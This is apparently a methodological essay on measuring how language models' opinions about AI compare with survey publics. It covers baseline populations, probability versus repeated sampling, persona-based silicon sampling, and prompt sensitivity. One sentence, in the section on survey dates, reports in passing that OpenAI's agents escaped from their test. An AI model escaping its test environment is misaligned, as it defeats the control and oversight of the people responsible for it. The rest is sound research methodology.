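Developers offer the best-known chatbots in many countries. Comparing a model with people in all of them would avoid having to choose one country, but no survey quite allows this. Pew reports the median of its national percentages, which gives Hungary the same weight as India. A figure weighted by population would depend heavily on India, where a quarter of people didn't answer in 2025. Pew's 37 countries also exclude China, which Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes with several Southeast Asian countries in its discussion of the most optimistic publics.

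In the countries that Pew did include, answers differ by wealth, more on some items than on others. In Pew Research Center's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026), a median of 55% of adults in high-income countries expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, compared with 36% in middle-income countries. The medians for adults who were more concerned than excited about AI were closer, at 40% and 31%. A median of 9% in high-income countries and 28% in middle-income countries had heard nothing at all about AI, and it isn't obvious what these people's answers to an opinion question about it mean.

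Gallup deals with this by first asking people whether they are aware of AI and skipping the attitude questions for those who are not. In *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, Lau and Nugroho (2026) explain how it designed the questions for its World Poll, which covers more than 140 countries. Interviewers tried draft questions on 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Many who knew of AI but had never used it still gave reasoned answers, so Gallup chose to ask non-users the attitude questions too. It dropped a question that made people choose between "more hopeful" and "more worried" because participants kept insisting they were both, and replaced it with separate yes-or-no questions about feelings such as happiness and worry.

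A September 2026 headline about Gallup's results, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026), seems to contradict Pew's findings. Chalfant reports that positive feelings outnumbered negative ones in 34 of 37 countries. Gallup and Pew asked different questions, which probably explains much of the discrepancy, but they also surveyed different populations. Pew found that 26% of Germans who had heard a lot about AI were mainly concerned, compared with 41% of those who had heard little or nothing. In about half of Pew's countries, however, people who had heard a lot were more likely to expect job losses. Leaving out the least informed people could therefore make a country look more positive about AI in general but more pessimistic about employment.

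*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus et al., 2023) introduced GlobalOpinionQA, the best-known dataset for comparing a model with many countries at once. It contains 2,556 survey questions and the answers given in each country. The questions come from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey and cover subjects such as politics and religion, with no particular focus on AI. For each question, the researchers recorded the probability that a model from Anthropic assigned to each option. They then scored how similar this distribution was to the distribution of answers in each country, and averaged each country's scores over all the questions.

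The model's default answers were most similar to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. When the researchers asked how someone from a particular country would respond, the model's answers moved toward that country's, but sometimes relied on stereotypes. Translating the questions did not reliably make the answers most similar to those of people who speak the language, so a researcher can't assume that asking a question in Turkish will produce the views of Turkish speakers.

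GlobalOpinionQA replaced a single American baseline with a ranking of countries, but the ranking depends on how the researcher gets the model's answers. Liu, Kaneko and Chu found a difference between option probabilities and written percentages, so a score based on probabilities alone could understate what a model can report about a country. The ranking also averages across subjects. A model's answers could be closest to Americans' on religion and to Germans' on AI, and a researcher would need questions about AI to find the second result.

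Language gives some reason to expect such a split, though nobody has shown that it causes one. YouGov surveyed nine Western countries and found that people in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States were consistently more negative about AI than people in the other five, all in Western Europe. If a model learned its attitudes mainly from ordinary people writing in English, its answers might lean toward concern. But companies, journalists and researchers also write much of what appears online about AI.

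### People who use chatbots

Someone worried about a model's influence may care most about the people who talk to it, whose views differ from other people's. Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 British adults in December 2025 for *Large Language Models in the UK*, asking them to place themselves on a scale from 0 (more harms than benefits) to 100 (more benefits than harms). People who used language models at least once a week scored nearly 19 points higher than other respondents, after the researchers accounted for age, gender, education and political views.

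Enock and Margetts matched their sample to the national population on age, gender and region, and they call it nationally representative. But they recruited it through Prolific, a website where people sign up to answer surveys, and they acknowledge that its members are likely to be more comfortable online than the general population. Almost 93% of the respondents had used a language model. Enock and Margetts cite a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC that put the national figure at 58%.

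This affects the overall result as well as the estimates of use. The average score was 56.7, which is slightly positive. About 68% of the sample used language models every week, while the Ipsos survey found 35%. If weekly users made up 35% of the sample and still scored 19 points above everyone else, the average would drop by about six points, to roughly 50.5. This rough correction removes nearly all the apparent optimism. The survey is therefore a doubtful baseline for the British public, though it is a reasonable source on how users differ from non-users.

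Researchers also need to define "user." About half of U.S. adults use chatbots, but Gottfried and colleagues found that only 24% used them daily in February 2026. They also found that 44% used ChatGPT and 6% used Claude. A researcher comparing Claude's answers with the views of its own users would have had only about 300 people from Pew's sample of 5,119, with a margin of error of at least 5.6 points. Heavier use is also not always a sign of enthusiasm. Younger Americans use chatbots more than older ones, but 48% of those under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over.

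A more basic problem is that users' opinions may already reflect what chatbots have told them. If a model persuaded its users that AI was harmless, it would match their opinions more closely the more it influenced them. Researchers studying influence would learn more by comparing the model with non-users, or with a survey taken before people began using it.

### Researchers, workers and citizens who have deliberated

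AI researchers know more than most people about what AI systems can do, but they have also chosen to work on them. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Yam pointed out that Pew's experts were employed in the field they were judging. The interviewer suggested that people who expected AI to do harm might not have entered the field, and Yam agreed that they might not have stayed. Pew's survey found that 73% of experts and 23% of the public expected AI to improve how people do their jobs. Knowledge and self-selection may each explain part of that difference.

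AI experts also don't necessarily know the jobs that AI might affect. Pew asked experts and the public about truck drivers' jobs, but neither group's answers show what truck drivers think. Drivers know what their work involves besides driving, such as securing a load or dealing with a customer who isn't there. They also have a reason to hope that machines can't do their job. A national poll includes too few people in most occupations to give usable figures for them, so the researcher would need a separate survey of those workers.

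People in the same line of work can also have different interests. One man Gallup interviewed in South Africa counted ChatGPT as his company's 15th employee and was uneasy about job losses in his country, but the company's 14 human employees might have answered differently.

Comparing a model with citizens who have deliberated about AI may answer the complaint that the public hasn't thought about it. In a deliberative poll, a format devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, organisers recruit a random sample of the public, give them balanced briefing material, and let them discuss it in small groups and question specialists. Participants answer the same questionnaire before and after. Their final answers estimate what the public might think if it had the time and information to consider the issue. This seems a fairer comparison for a model, because its training text contains most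 of the published arguments on each side.

But the organisers choose the briefing material and the specialists, and those choices can affect the outcome. The method is also expensive, so it covers few questions and rarely provides a trend over time. And the final answers come from people who have read the material and heard the specialists, which most of the public hasn't done. A model that matched those answers could still be far from the views of nearly everyone who uses it.

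### Fitting the population to the question

Which of these groups is the right baseline depends on the item. Pew's question about excitement and concern is about a personal feeling. AI researchers' feelings are interesting, but they are no more correct than anyone else's, and nobody is an expert on how other people feel. The general public or the model's users are therefore a sensible baseline for this question.

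A *forecast*, such as that AI will reduce the number of jobs by 2046, will eventually turn out right or wrong. Relevant expertise should help. AI researchers may know which tasks a machine will be able to do, but employment also depends on wages, regulation and what customers want, so labour economists might be a better choice. The best comparison is with the actual outcome. Until that is known, a difference between the model and any group shows only that their forecasts disagree.

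For a *policy preference*, such as whether the government should restrict AI development, the best comparison group is the public of the country whose government would act, because they will live under the policy. If the proposal is unfamiliar, the best group is a sample of that public who have deliberated about it. AI researchers can say what a rule would do, but their views on whether its benefits outweigh its harms count no more than other citizens' views, and some of them work for companies that the rule would bind.

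Some items call for *technical knowledge*, such as whether a language model can accurately report how it reached an answer. The public's answers would largely be guesses, and pollsters seldom collect them. Yam said that Pew avoids terms such as "algorithmic bias" in surveys of the public, and that even a phrase about AI recognising patterns in data would confuse some respondents. Researchers should compare the model's answers on these items with those of specialists or, if experiments have settled the question, with the experimental results rather than opinions.

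Many items belong to more than one of these types. Whether AI will have a "positive effect" on the country is partly a forecast of what will happen and partly a judgement of whether it is good. A researcher may be better than the public at predicting that AI will speed up drug development and close call centres, but that gives her no special authority on whether the faster drug development is worth the closures. So neither 17% nor 56% is the single correct baseline for the made-up model. Choosing a suitable population also doesn't settle whether the model should agree with it.

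### Matching the dates

Americans' concern about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in 2023, according to Pew Research Center. That jump accounts for nearly all of the rise since 2021, and the figure has barely changed since. In Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), which covers 32 countries, attitudes also moved most between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, around the arrival of ChatGPT. A model trained on text from before 2023 could therefore differ from today's public by 14 points just because it reflects the opinion of its time. For a model whose training text ends in 2024, this would explain a difference of about one point.

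The national figure can stay the same while the figures for groups within the country change. Pew Research Center's *What do young people around the world think about AI?* (2026) reports that the share of Americans aged 18 to 34 who were mainly concerned rose from 40% in 2024 to 55% in 2026. Among Swedes under 35, the share rose from 24% to 45% in one year. A model that chose "more concerned" in 40% of its answers would have matched young Americans in 2024 but would be 15 points below them in 2026.

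The right survey date depends on what the researcher wants to know. A researcher needs the latest survey to find out whether a model differs from the people who use it today. An older survey is a fairer test of whether training pushed the model away from the opinions in its source text. It is hard to say how old that survey should be, because a developer's stated cut-off gives only the date of the newest training text, and much of the rest is older. Comparing the model with both surveys shows how much of the gap comes from changes in public opinion.

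Survey interviews can take place long before publication, so researchers should go by the interview dates. Enock and Margetts published their December 2025 survey in July 2026. Pew published its 37-country results in September, but 444.hu notes that the interviews outside the United States ended in May, before OpenAI's agents escaped from their test. A chatbot that can search the web may have read about the escape when it answers, unlike those respondents.

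## Turning a poll question into a set of model answers

To compare a model with a survey baseline, a researcher needs the model's distribution of answers to the same question. She can get it by reading the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options or by asking the question repeatedly and counting the answers. These two methods can give different results for the same model.

### Reading the probabilities

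Santurkar and colleagues used the first method in 2023. They took 1,498 questions from 15 surveys of Pew's panel and called the dataset OpinionQA. They edited the questions as little as possible, but rewrote those that referred to an earlier question, because they gave the model each question alone. They dropped questions whose wording depended on the respondent's previous answer.

The prompt gives the question, then the lettered options on separate lines, then the word "Answer:", so the natural next token is a letter. The researchers looked up the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to each letter, instead of having it write one. To get each option's share, they converted the logarithms back to probabilities and divided each by the total for all the options except "Refused", which they analysed separately.

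In one example, they had text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the time, answer as a Democrat when asked how much easy legal access to guns contributes to gun violence. The logarithms of the probabilities were −0.6 for "a great deal", −0.8 for "a fair amount", and −13.4 and −14.8 for the other two options. Raising e to these powers gives 0.549, 0.449 and two numbers of about a millionth or less. Dividing each by their total, 0.998, gives an answer distribution of 55%, 45%, 0% and 0%.

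The division hides how much probability the model assigned to tokens that weren't letters. Even if the letters received only 30% in total, it would scale them up to 100%. Santurkar and colleagues checked for this and found that the letters received at least 30% on average, which they considered reasonable. OpenAI disclosed only the 100 most likely tokens and AI21 Labs only the ten most likely, so the researchers had to estimate an upper limit on the probability of any letter missing from the list.

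In May 2017, Pew put 96 questions to 4,135 people in a survey on automation and driverless vehicles, one of the 15 surveys in the dataset. One question asked whether people would feel better or worse about computer programs making hiring decisions if the programs considered candidates' social media posts. Across the whole dataset, the researchers labelled 43 questions as about robots, 17 as about autonomous vehicles and seven as about voice assistants. The newest survey ended in July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, so these baselines are too old to show how a current model compares with today's public.

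The model results are also dated, since Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all released before April 2023. On most topics, the models' answers differed from the American public's about as much as Democrats' answers differed from Republicans' on climate change. Models post-trained with human feedback matched the public less closely than base models did. The base models' answers were closest to those of people with lower incomes and moderate views, while the answers of OpenAI's post-trained models were closest to those of liberal, well-educated people with high incomes. Text-davinci-003 typically assigned more than 99% probability to one option, as it did for approval of Joe Biden. The overall alignment scores average many subjects, so they don't show how the models answered questions about automation.

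### When the first letter misleads

Comparing the probabilities of the answer letters suited models that simply continued a text. According to *Look at the Text* (2024), models such as GPT-3 followed instructions so poorly that their written answers were hard to interpret, so ranking the options by probability was a reasonable substitute.

A chatbot is more likely to reply in a sentence. If asked whether AI makes it feel excited or concerned, it might begin with "I" and explain that it has no feelings. A researcher can still turn the small probabilities of A, B and C at that first position into percentages, but the model was unlikely to give any of those answers. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token probabilities heavily misrepresented the text that post-trained models wrote. The problem is most serious for sensitive questions, which a model is likely to refuse to answer.

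When a model reasons before it answers, the probabilities of the final answer letters depend on the reasoning it has written. Measuring them once would describe the answer after only one chain of reasoning. To get the model's overall distribution, the researcher would have to let it reason many times.

### Asking repeatedly

Researchers can't get any probabilities from many commercial models, so they ask the question repeatedly, starting a new conversation each time. They then need a rule for matching each reply to one of the poll's options.

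Kauk asked for replies in JSON, a format with named fields that a program can read. He sent 3,330 queries about the risk of an AI catastrophe and got 3,220 valid answers. In 419 of those, his program had to extract the JSON from surrounding text. A program that accepted only pure JSON would have thrown away 13% of the valid answers, and perhaps most of the answers from some models. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) told two models to return only the exact wording of one option. Their program failed to match only 19 of 420,000 answers to an option.

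A fixed format produces tidy data partly by preventing the model from hedging. Researchers can instead let the model reply freely and have a person or a program assign the reply to an option. This is closer to what a chatbot user would see, but the result then depends partly on the coding. One coder might count "I'm cautiously optimistic, though the risks are real" as more excited than concerned, and another might count it as equally both. Suchecki and Florès describe an automated method, Semantic Similarity Rating, which compares a free reply with reference statements that someone has to write for the points on a scale.

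Shares counted from repeated runs have sampling error, and the standard formula for a poll's margin of error also applies to them if the runs are independent. If a model picks "more concerned than excited" in 30 of 100 runs, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7/100), or about nine points, so the model's long-run share is probably between 21% and 39%. With 1,000 runs, the margin would be about three points.

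The formula fails when every run gives the same answer, because it then gives an error of zero. In that case, it is more useful to estimate how often the model could give other answers without any appearing in the sample. If the model gives other answers with probability q, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − q)^n. That chance falls to about 5% at q = 3% for 100 runs, but only at q = 45% for five runs. Five identical answers are therefore compatible with a model that answers differently almost half the time.

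When the answer is a number, averaging a few runs can make it much more reliable, as Kauk's data show. He calculated the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in answers that comes from lasting differences between models and their settings rather than chance differences between runs. It was 0.54 for a single run, so if he had ranked his models on one run each, nearly half of the variation in their scores would have been due to chance. For the average of five runs, it was 0.85.

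### What the spread of answers means

A researcher can change a result such as the imaginary 5% excited, 25% concerned and 70% equal without changing the model, by adjusting a setting called temperature. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) explains that this setting controls how varied the generated text is. A temperature of T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 100%. At a temperature of 1, the example stays at 5/25/70. At 0.5 it becomes roughly 0/11/88, and at 0 the software always chooses "equal".

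Chatbots are also bad at varying their answers when asked to. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) gave GPT-4o a target of 70% A and 30% B and asked for one draw at a time. It answered A in all 200 calls. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of calls.

They then gave GPT-4o questions from OpinionQA and descriptions of people to imitate. They repeated 100 combinations of person and question 50 times each, and for 57 of them GPT-4o gave the same answer every time. Asking once for the population's distribution of answers worked much better, as Liu and colleagues and Grief-Albert and colleagues also found. Matching Pew's results would have required changing 22% of the answers in that distribution, compared with 46% of the answers GPT-4o gave when imitating people.

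Post-training seems to be a large part of the cause. Jang and colleagues compared three small base models with their post-trained versions, and each post-trained version reproduced the requested distributions less accurately. In OLMo 2, another model family, the error grew at each stage of post-training. The researchers note that rewarding a single preferred answer makes repeating it the best strategy, though they haven't isolated which part of the training is responsible. If a model gives the same answer to Pew's item 100 times, this may reflect how its developer trained it to reply, and it isn't evidence that the people who wrote its training text agreed with one another.

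Using many models doesn't solve the problem, because models from the same developer often share training text and methods. Kauk's 241 models came from only 33 developers, an average of 7.3 each. Survey statisticians adjust for this kind of clustering by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average cluster size and ρ is the correlation between answers within a cluster. If ρ were 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, the 241 models would give about as much information as 58 independent ones.

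Models from different developers aren't fully independent either, because developers train on much of the same text. In Kauk's study, 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. The models' estimates had a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points, compared with 23.0 among the AI researchers who answered the same question. Kauk doesn't treat this agreement as 241 independent judgments. The models also don't represent any obvious population, since he took them from one platform's catalogue, where an obscure model counts as much as one with millions of users.

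### Giving the model a persona

To get human-like variation, researchers usually give the model many different identities. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) named this method silicon sampling in *Out of One, Many*. They used the details of thousands of real participants in American surveys to write a short first-person description of each, such as "Politically, I am a strong Republican." GPT-3 then continued each description as that person.

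The method is meant to correct for the unrepresentative mix of people who write online. The researcher takes the mix of backgrounds from a representative survey and uses the model only to predict how people with each background would answer. The method works only if the model predicts each group's answers correctly. If 60% of a model's older personas and 40% of its younger ones chose "more concerned", and the two groups were equally large in the population, the estimate would be 50%, regardless of how many young people had written the training text.

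Argyle and colleagues called that ability "algorithmic fidelity" and found encouraging evidence of it in American politics. In one test, GPT-3 and real people each listed four words to describe supporters of a party. Human judges thought people had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. The researchers claimed only that the model could reproduce patterns within groups, and explicitly not that it could simulate a specific individual.

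Work from 2026 supports that caution, though none of the studies described here used questions about attitudes toward AI. Suchecki and Florès built 14,000 personas, each based on one real participant in the European Social Survey. Each persona listed 31 facts, including age, country, health and personal values. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 questions on matters such as trust, immigration and climate change, and the researchers compared each answer with the real person's.

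Among real people, these facts accounted for 19% of the variation in answers. The rest came from disagreement between people with similar profiles and the usual inconsistency of survey answers. The same facts produced variation equal to 62% of the human total in Gemini's answers and 47% in GPT-5-mini's. Both models' answers therefore depended on the profile much more than real people's did. Two 47-year-old Polish women with the same education and values might disagree about climate change, but a model would tend to give the same answer for both.

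The correlation between the model's answer and the real person's was only 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. Nobody could predict a person's answers exactly from 31 facts, so a fair benchmark is the correlation of about 0.44 reached by a statistical model fitted to the human answers. Both language models fell well short of that. Asking again did little to add the missing individual variation. When GPT-5-mini answered as the same personas three times, the variation between runs was only 12% as large as the human variation that the profiles couldn't explain.

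Some of this may be due to the prompt, which told the models to role-play "as a consumer" and always listed personal values just before the question. But Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, used a different model and prompt and also found that simulated opinions varied less than real ones, though the averages were moderately accurate. They had GPT-5.4 imitate only 2,012 Singaporean survey respondents, 30 times each, to produce 60,360 simulated respondents.

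Personas can also combine answers in ways that real people don't. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, had six models answer 100 questions from each of two surveys of Americans. They measured how far each real person's full set of answers was from the most similar simulated set. Under the main settings, all six models did worse than a simple program that drew each answer from the human results independently of the others. The program had the advantage of using the real answer distributions, and some models matched or beat it under other settings, such as more reasoning.

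A model can therefore choose the most likely answer for each persona and still misrepresent the group. If it chose "more concerned than excited" for every persona under 30, it would give that group's most common answer but leave out the 45% of young Americans who didn't choose it.

### What a study must record

Readers can't interpret a model's answers, or check them later, without knowing how the researcher obtained them. At a minimum, a study should report the following:

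| Record | Why it matters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | One product name can cover several models | Suchecki and Florès name the dated version gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07 |
| Date of the runs | Developers change or withdraw models | Kauk started all his runs on 6 November 2026 |
| System prompt | These standing instructions, placed before the user's message, can alter the model's tone or identity | Kauk used none |
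| Temperature | It changes how often less likely answers appear | Lam and colleagues set it to 1.0 |
| Reasoning setting | It controls how much the model works through before answering | Kumagae and Kaneko used the lowest level for commercial models in their main tests |
| Web access | A model that can search might find the poll's published results | Kauk allowed none |
| Number of runs | It determines the sampling error | Kauk used five for each model and setting |

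Some of these entries need a short explanation. Kauk left the temperature at each provider's default, which reflects ordinary use but may differ between models. Suchecki and Florès couldn't choose a temperature for GPT-5-mini because OpenAI doesn't let users set one for that series. In such cases, researchers should state that the setting was unavailable. They should also state whether they used the public chatbot or connected to the model directly, since a chatbot app usually adds its own system prompt and may search the web.

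The record should also include the exact prompt, the rule for reading replies and the number of unusable replies. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) examines how agreement with human data is affected by the choice of model, the temperature or reasoning effort, the amount of demographic detail and the way of sampling answers from a scale. A researcher who tries several combinations and reports only one could select the result she expected, even unintentionally. Fixing the settings before the first run guards against this, and publishing the raw replies, as Kauk did, lets other people recode the answers.

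## How wording, option order and settings change the answers

Even with a full record of the prompt, a reader can't tell whether a slightly different prompt would have produced another answer. *Prompt sensitivity* is a change in a model's answers caused by details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the options or the choice between "view" and "opinion". If this change is larger than the gap between the model's answers and the public's, nobody can say in which direction the model differs. Researchers have measured prompt sensitivity mostly with questions about politics, morality, personality or law. Their experiments show what could distort a model's answers about AI, but the effects might be larger or smaller.

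### Option order and letters

Option order affects people too, so Pew Research Center rotates "more excited than concerned" and "more concerned than excited" across respondents, which roughly cancels out any advantage of coming first. In its question about jobs, Pew also rotates "more jobs" and "fewer jobs" but keeps "will not make much difference" and "not sure" last. A researcher who puts these questions to a model should copy this arrangement, using each order in half of the runs.

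Models can also tend to choose a particular letter, whatever answer it labels. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 questions from the U.S. Census Bureau's American Community Survey to 39 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They measured the probability each model gave to each answer letter, as Santurkar and colleagues had done, and shuffled the answers so that each one appeared beside each letter. With k options, a model that ignores the letters should choose A in 1/k of the cases. The researchers called any departure from that figure "A-bias", where "bias" means a systematic effect of the question's format. Every model showed A-bias, and it was strongest in small models.

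When the researchers averaged over the shuffled orders, the base models gave nearly equal probability to every option on every question, even when asked whether they had given birth in the past year, to which most people answer no. Post-trained models' answers varied more from question to question. But even GPT-4's answers were closer to the census results than to an equal split on only six of the 25 questions.

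This undermines Santurkar and colleagues' finding that base models' answers were closest to those of people with lower incomes and people with moderate views. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated the analysis on the same Pew questions and found that, among income and political groups, these had answers closest to an even split. A model that spread its answers evenly would therefore resemble them whatever it had learned from its training text.

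Newer tests differ on how much order matters. *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) put World Values Survey questions to nine models, and all nine favoured the last option to some degree. *AuAu* (2026), a test of authoritarian attitudes in models, found that reversing the answer scale raised the average score by only 0.03, and that models' scores in the two orders correlated at 0.93. However, an average over many statements can stay the same while individual answers move in opposite directions, and a comparison with a poll may depend on a single item.

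A preference for the last option would be a particular problem with Pew's item, because "equally concerned and excited" always comes last. Copying Pew's rotation wouldn't reveal this preference, so the researcher should also run the item with "equally" in first and in second place. If a model chose "equally" in 70% of runs when it came last and 40% when it came first, much of the apparent neutrality would depend on the order of the options.

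No standard correction for option order would work for every model. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families on 20 moral dilemmas, using 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting. On yes-or-no questions, the two Gemini models favoured the first option, while the larger position effects in Claude models all favoured the last. Replacing "yes" and "no" with other labels could reverse the direction within the same model.

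### Agreeing with whatever is stated

A model may tend to agree with any statement, as some people do. Researchers can check for this by also asking about the reverse of a statement. Suppose a model agrees in 70% of runs that "AI will do more good than harm" and in 60% of runs that "AI will do more harm than good". These shares add up to 130%, but a consistent respondent's shares could total at most 100% because the two statements can't both be true.

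Disagreeing with the reversed statement counts as an optimistic answer, so the second version gives 100 − 60 = 40% optimistic answers. Averaging this with the original 70% gives a balanced score of 55%. The original result was 20 points above an even split, and 15 of those points came from the model's tendency to agree. If *a* is the percentage agreeing with the original statement and *r* the percentage agreeing with the reverse, the balanced score is (a + 100 − r)/2 and the tendency to agree is (a + r − 100)/2.

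The calculation assumes that the pull is equally strong in both versions. It also loses information about neutral answers, because someone who expects equal amounts of good and harm should disagree with both statements. A model that agreed with them in 20% and 10% of runs would also score 55%, although it rejected both in most runs. Researchers should therefore report the two original shares alongside the average. The human baseline should be calculated and reported in the same way, which is possible only if the pollster asked both versions.

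Real models can behave much like the one in the example. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five models thousands of questions about legal texts, changing only the phrasing. In English, Llama-3.1-8B answered "yes" to 67% of the questions that began "Do you agree" and to 59% of the same questions when they began "Do you disagree". For three of the other models, the two shares added up to between 120% and 130%. GPT-4o's added up to 98%, close to the 100% that consistent answers would give.

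Braun concludes that models lean toward answering "no" in English. He compares the number of "no" answers with how often each model chose the second of two neutral options. But answering "no" to a "Do you disagree" question corresponds to choosing the first option, which all five models had chosen more often. Even a consistent model would therefore appear to lean toward "no". Comparing the "agree" and "disagree" versions avoids this problem and suggests a lean toward "yes" in four of the five models.

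His data do show that a yes-or-no format can change the result considerably. GPT-4o chose the first option for 63% of the English questions when both options were named, but for only 37% when it had to answer yes or no. These questions have correct answers, so the change can't reflect a difference of opinion.

Braun followed up a study by Tjuatja and colleagues, who tested an earlier generation of models, including Llama 2 and GPT-3, for five known human survey biases. Changes in wording affected the models' answers, but not consistently in the way they affect people's. Braun points out that the test for a bias toward agreeing used only 176 questions and added phrases such as "wouldn't you agree", which make the meaning of "yes" ambiguous.

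Reversing a yes-or-no question can fail to reveal a habit of agreeing, because a "yes" answer affirms the question, uses a particular word and often picks the first option. Huang separated these effects by asking models whether they approved or opposed, swapping the order of the options, and replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. On his scale, −1 means that a model always answers "no", even to opposite questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning scored −0.91, of which −0.70 came from the word and −0.21 from its position. With neutral labels, it had almost no tendency to affirm or reject.

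GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model, showed the opposite pattern when it answered without reasoning. It scored only −0.08 on the yes-or-no test, which suggests almost no problem. With A and B as labels, however, its pull toward affirming whatever the question proposed was +0.42. A researcher therefore can't assume that a model that passes the reversed-question test in one format will pass it in another. The response format also matters most when a model has no strong leaning. Huang describes the probability of endorsing a course of action as

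p = σ((θ ± m)/s)

where θ is the model's leaning from −1 to 1, m is the pull of the format, s determines how gradually the answers change with the leaning, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns the result into a probability. With made-up values of m = 0.15 and s = 0.3, a model with no leaning would endorse the action 62% of the time in one format and 38% in the other. At θ = 0.9 the figures would be 97% and 92%. If a model is close to evenly divided on whether AI will do more good than harm, a small change of format could therefore reverse its majority answer.

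### Paraphrases and forced choices

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested how much a model's apparent politics depend on the prompt. They used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 statements such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents choose from four levels of agreement, with no neutral option. Of 12 earlier studies that gave the test to language models, 10 used prompts designed to make the model pick an option, and only 3 tested whether changes to the prompt altered the results.

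The researchers first removed the instruction to choose. All ten models then failed to pick an option for many of the statements, so the earlier studies had measured answers that most models would not normally give. Stronger instructions, including a warning that the user would otherwise lose their job, made some models comply more and others less.

They then changed only the opening question, using ten versions such as "What is your opinion on the following proposition". GPT-3.5 agreed that "sex outside marriage is usually immoral" when asked for its "thoughts" but disagreed when asked for its "view". It contradicted itself in this way on 23 of the 62 statements, and a small Mistral model did so on 14. On the political map, each model's two most distant results were further apart than Joe Biden and Donald Trump were in 2020.

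These figures show how often the answers reversed, but not how strongly the models leaned. The researchers set the temperature to zero, so a drop in the probability of "agree" from 51% to 49% would have reversed the answer in every run. They also included the warning about the user's job in every version. For both reasons, the results are a poor guide to how much a current chatbot's answers would vary under ordinary conditions.

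Finally, the researchers asked the models to take a clear side in free text, such as a blog post. The majority answer changed from "agree" in the multiple-choice test to "disagree" in the free text on 19 statements for GPT-3.5 and 23 for the Mistral model, and it never changed the other way. Either the multiple-choice format encouraged agreement or the writing task encouraged disagreement. The researchers could have learned more by reversing the statements. An earlier test by Hartmann and colleagues, which they cite, used negated statements, and GPT-3.5 appeared much more centrist.

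Huang's results with newer models are more encouraging. When he asked them to state a decision about a moral dilemma in their own words, 97.5% of the replies clearly chose one course of action. Within each combination of model and setting, these decisions correlated strongly with the balanced answers to closed questions (median correlation 0.87). This suggests that researchers can get similar patterns from free text and carefully balanced closed questions, although a correlation can miss a shift that affects every answer equally.

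Other paraphrase tests suggest that wording often moves an answer to a neighbouring option. In *The Generation Gap* (2024), eight versions of a prompt produced inconsistent answers to 56.3% of World Values Survey questions. However, on 95.5% of the questions, more than half the answers fell on one option or those next to it. A shift of one option may be small on a five-point scale, but on Pew's item it could move a model from "equally" to "more concerned", which would change the conclusion.

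Paraphrasing still changed the results in a test from January 2026, although the models were labelling data, not giving opinions. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports that rearranging an instruction's clauses changed the results by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other phrasings. Replacing words with synonyms changed them by only three points, which could have been due to chance.

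### Question order, language and settings

If a researcher asks several questions in one conversation, the model's input for each new question includes the earlier questions and answers. A model that has just listed the dangers of AI may give a more worried answer to the next item. Röttger and colleagues cite a study by Motoki and colleagues that put the Political Compass statements in 100 random orders and found substantial variation in the results. Starting a new conversation for each item avoids this, but people answer survey questions one after another, so the human baseline may still be affected by question order.

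The effect of language is harder to isolate. Braun found no consistent pattern in German or Polish, but he used different legal documents in each language, so the language may not be the reason. Translating the same questions, as Durmus and colleagues did, is a cleaner test. For Pew's item, researchers could use the versions Pew has already asked in other countries, so that the model and the survey respondents get the same question.

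Small changes to a system prompt may make little difference if they preserve its meaning. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) gave models half of the survey answers from each of 100 people and asked the models to infer the rest. The results were similar across four versions of an instruction to answer consistently. When told instead to contradict the earlier answers, the models agreed with the real people less often than expected by chance.

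Information about the user can matter more than such rewording. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) combined 573 questions with 22 prompt variations, some of which added a statement such as "I am a Democrat". All the models analysed for the effect of these statements changed their answers to some extent. Gemini models were the most sensitive, followed by Claude and then GPT. A chatbot that remembers a user's politics might therefore give that person a different answer from the one a researcher gets in an empty conversation.

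The same study queried 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. Their answers drifted and sometimes changed abruptly, in some cases without an announced update. If a researcher tests one wording in March and another in June, any difference in the answers could come from the wording or from a change in the model, so researchers should test all versions of a question within a short period and in random order.

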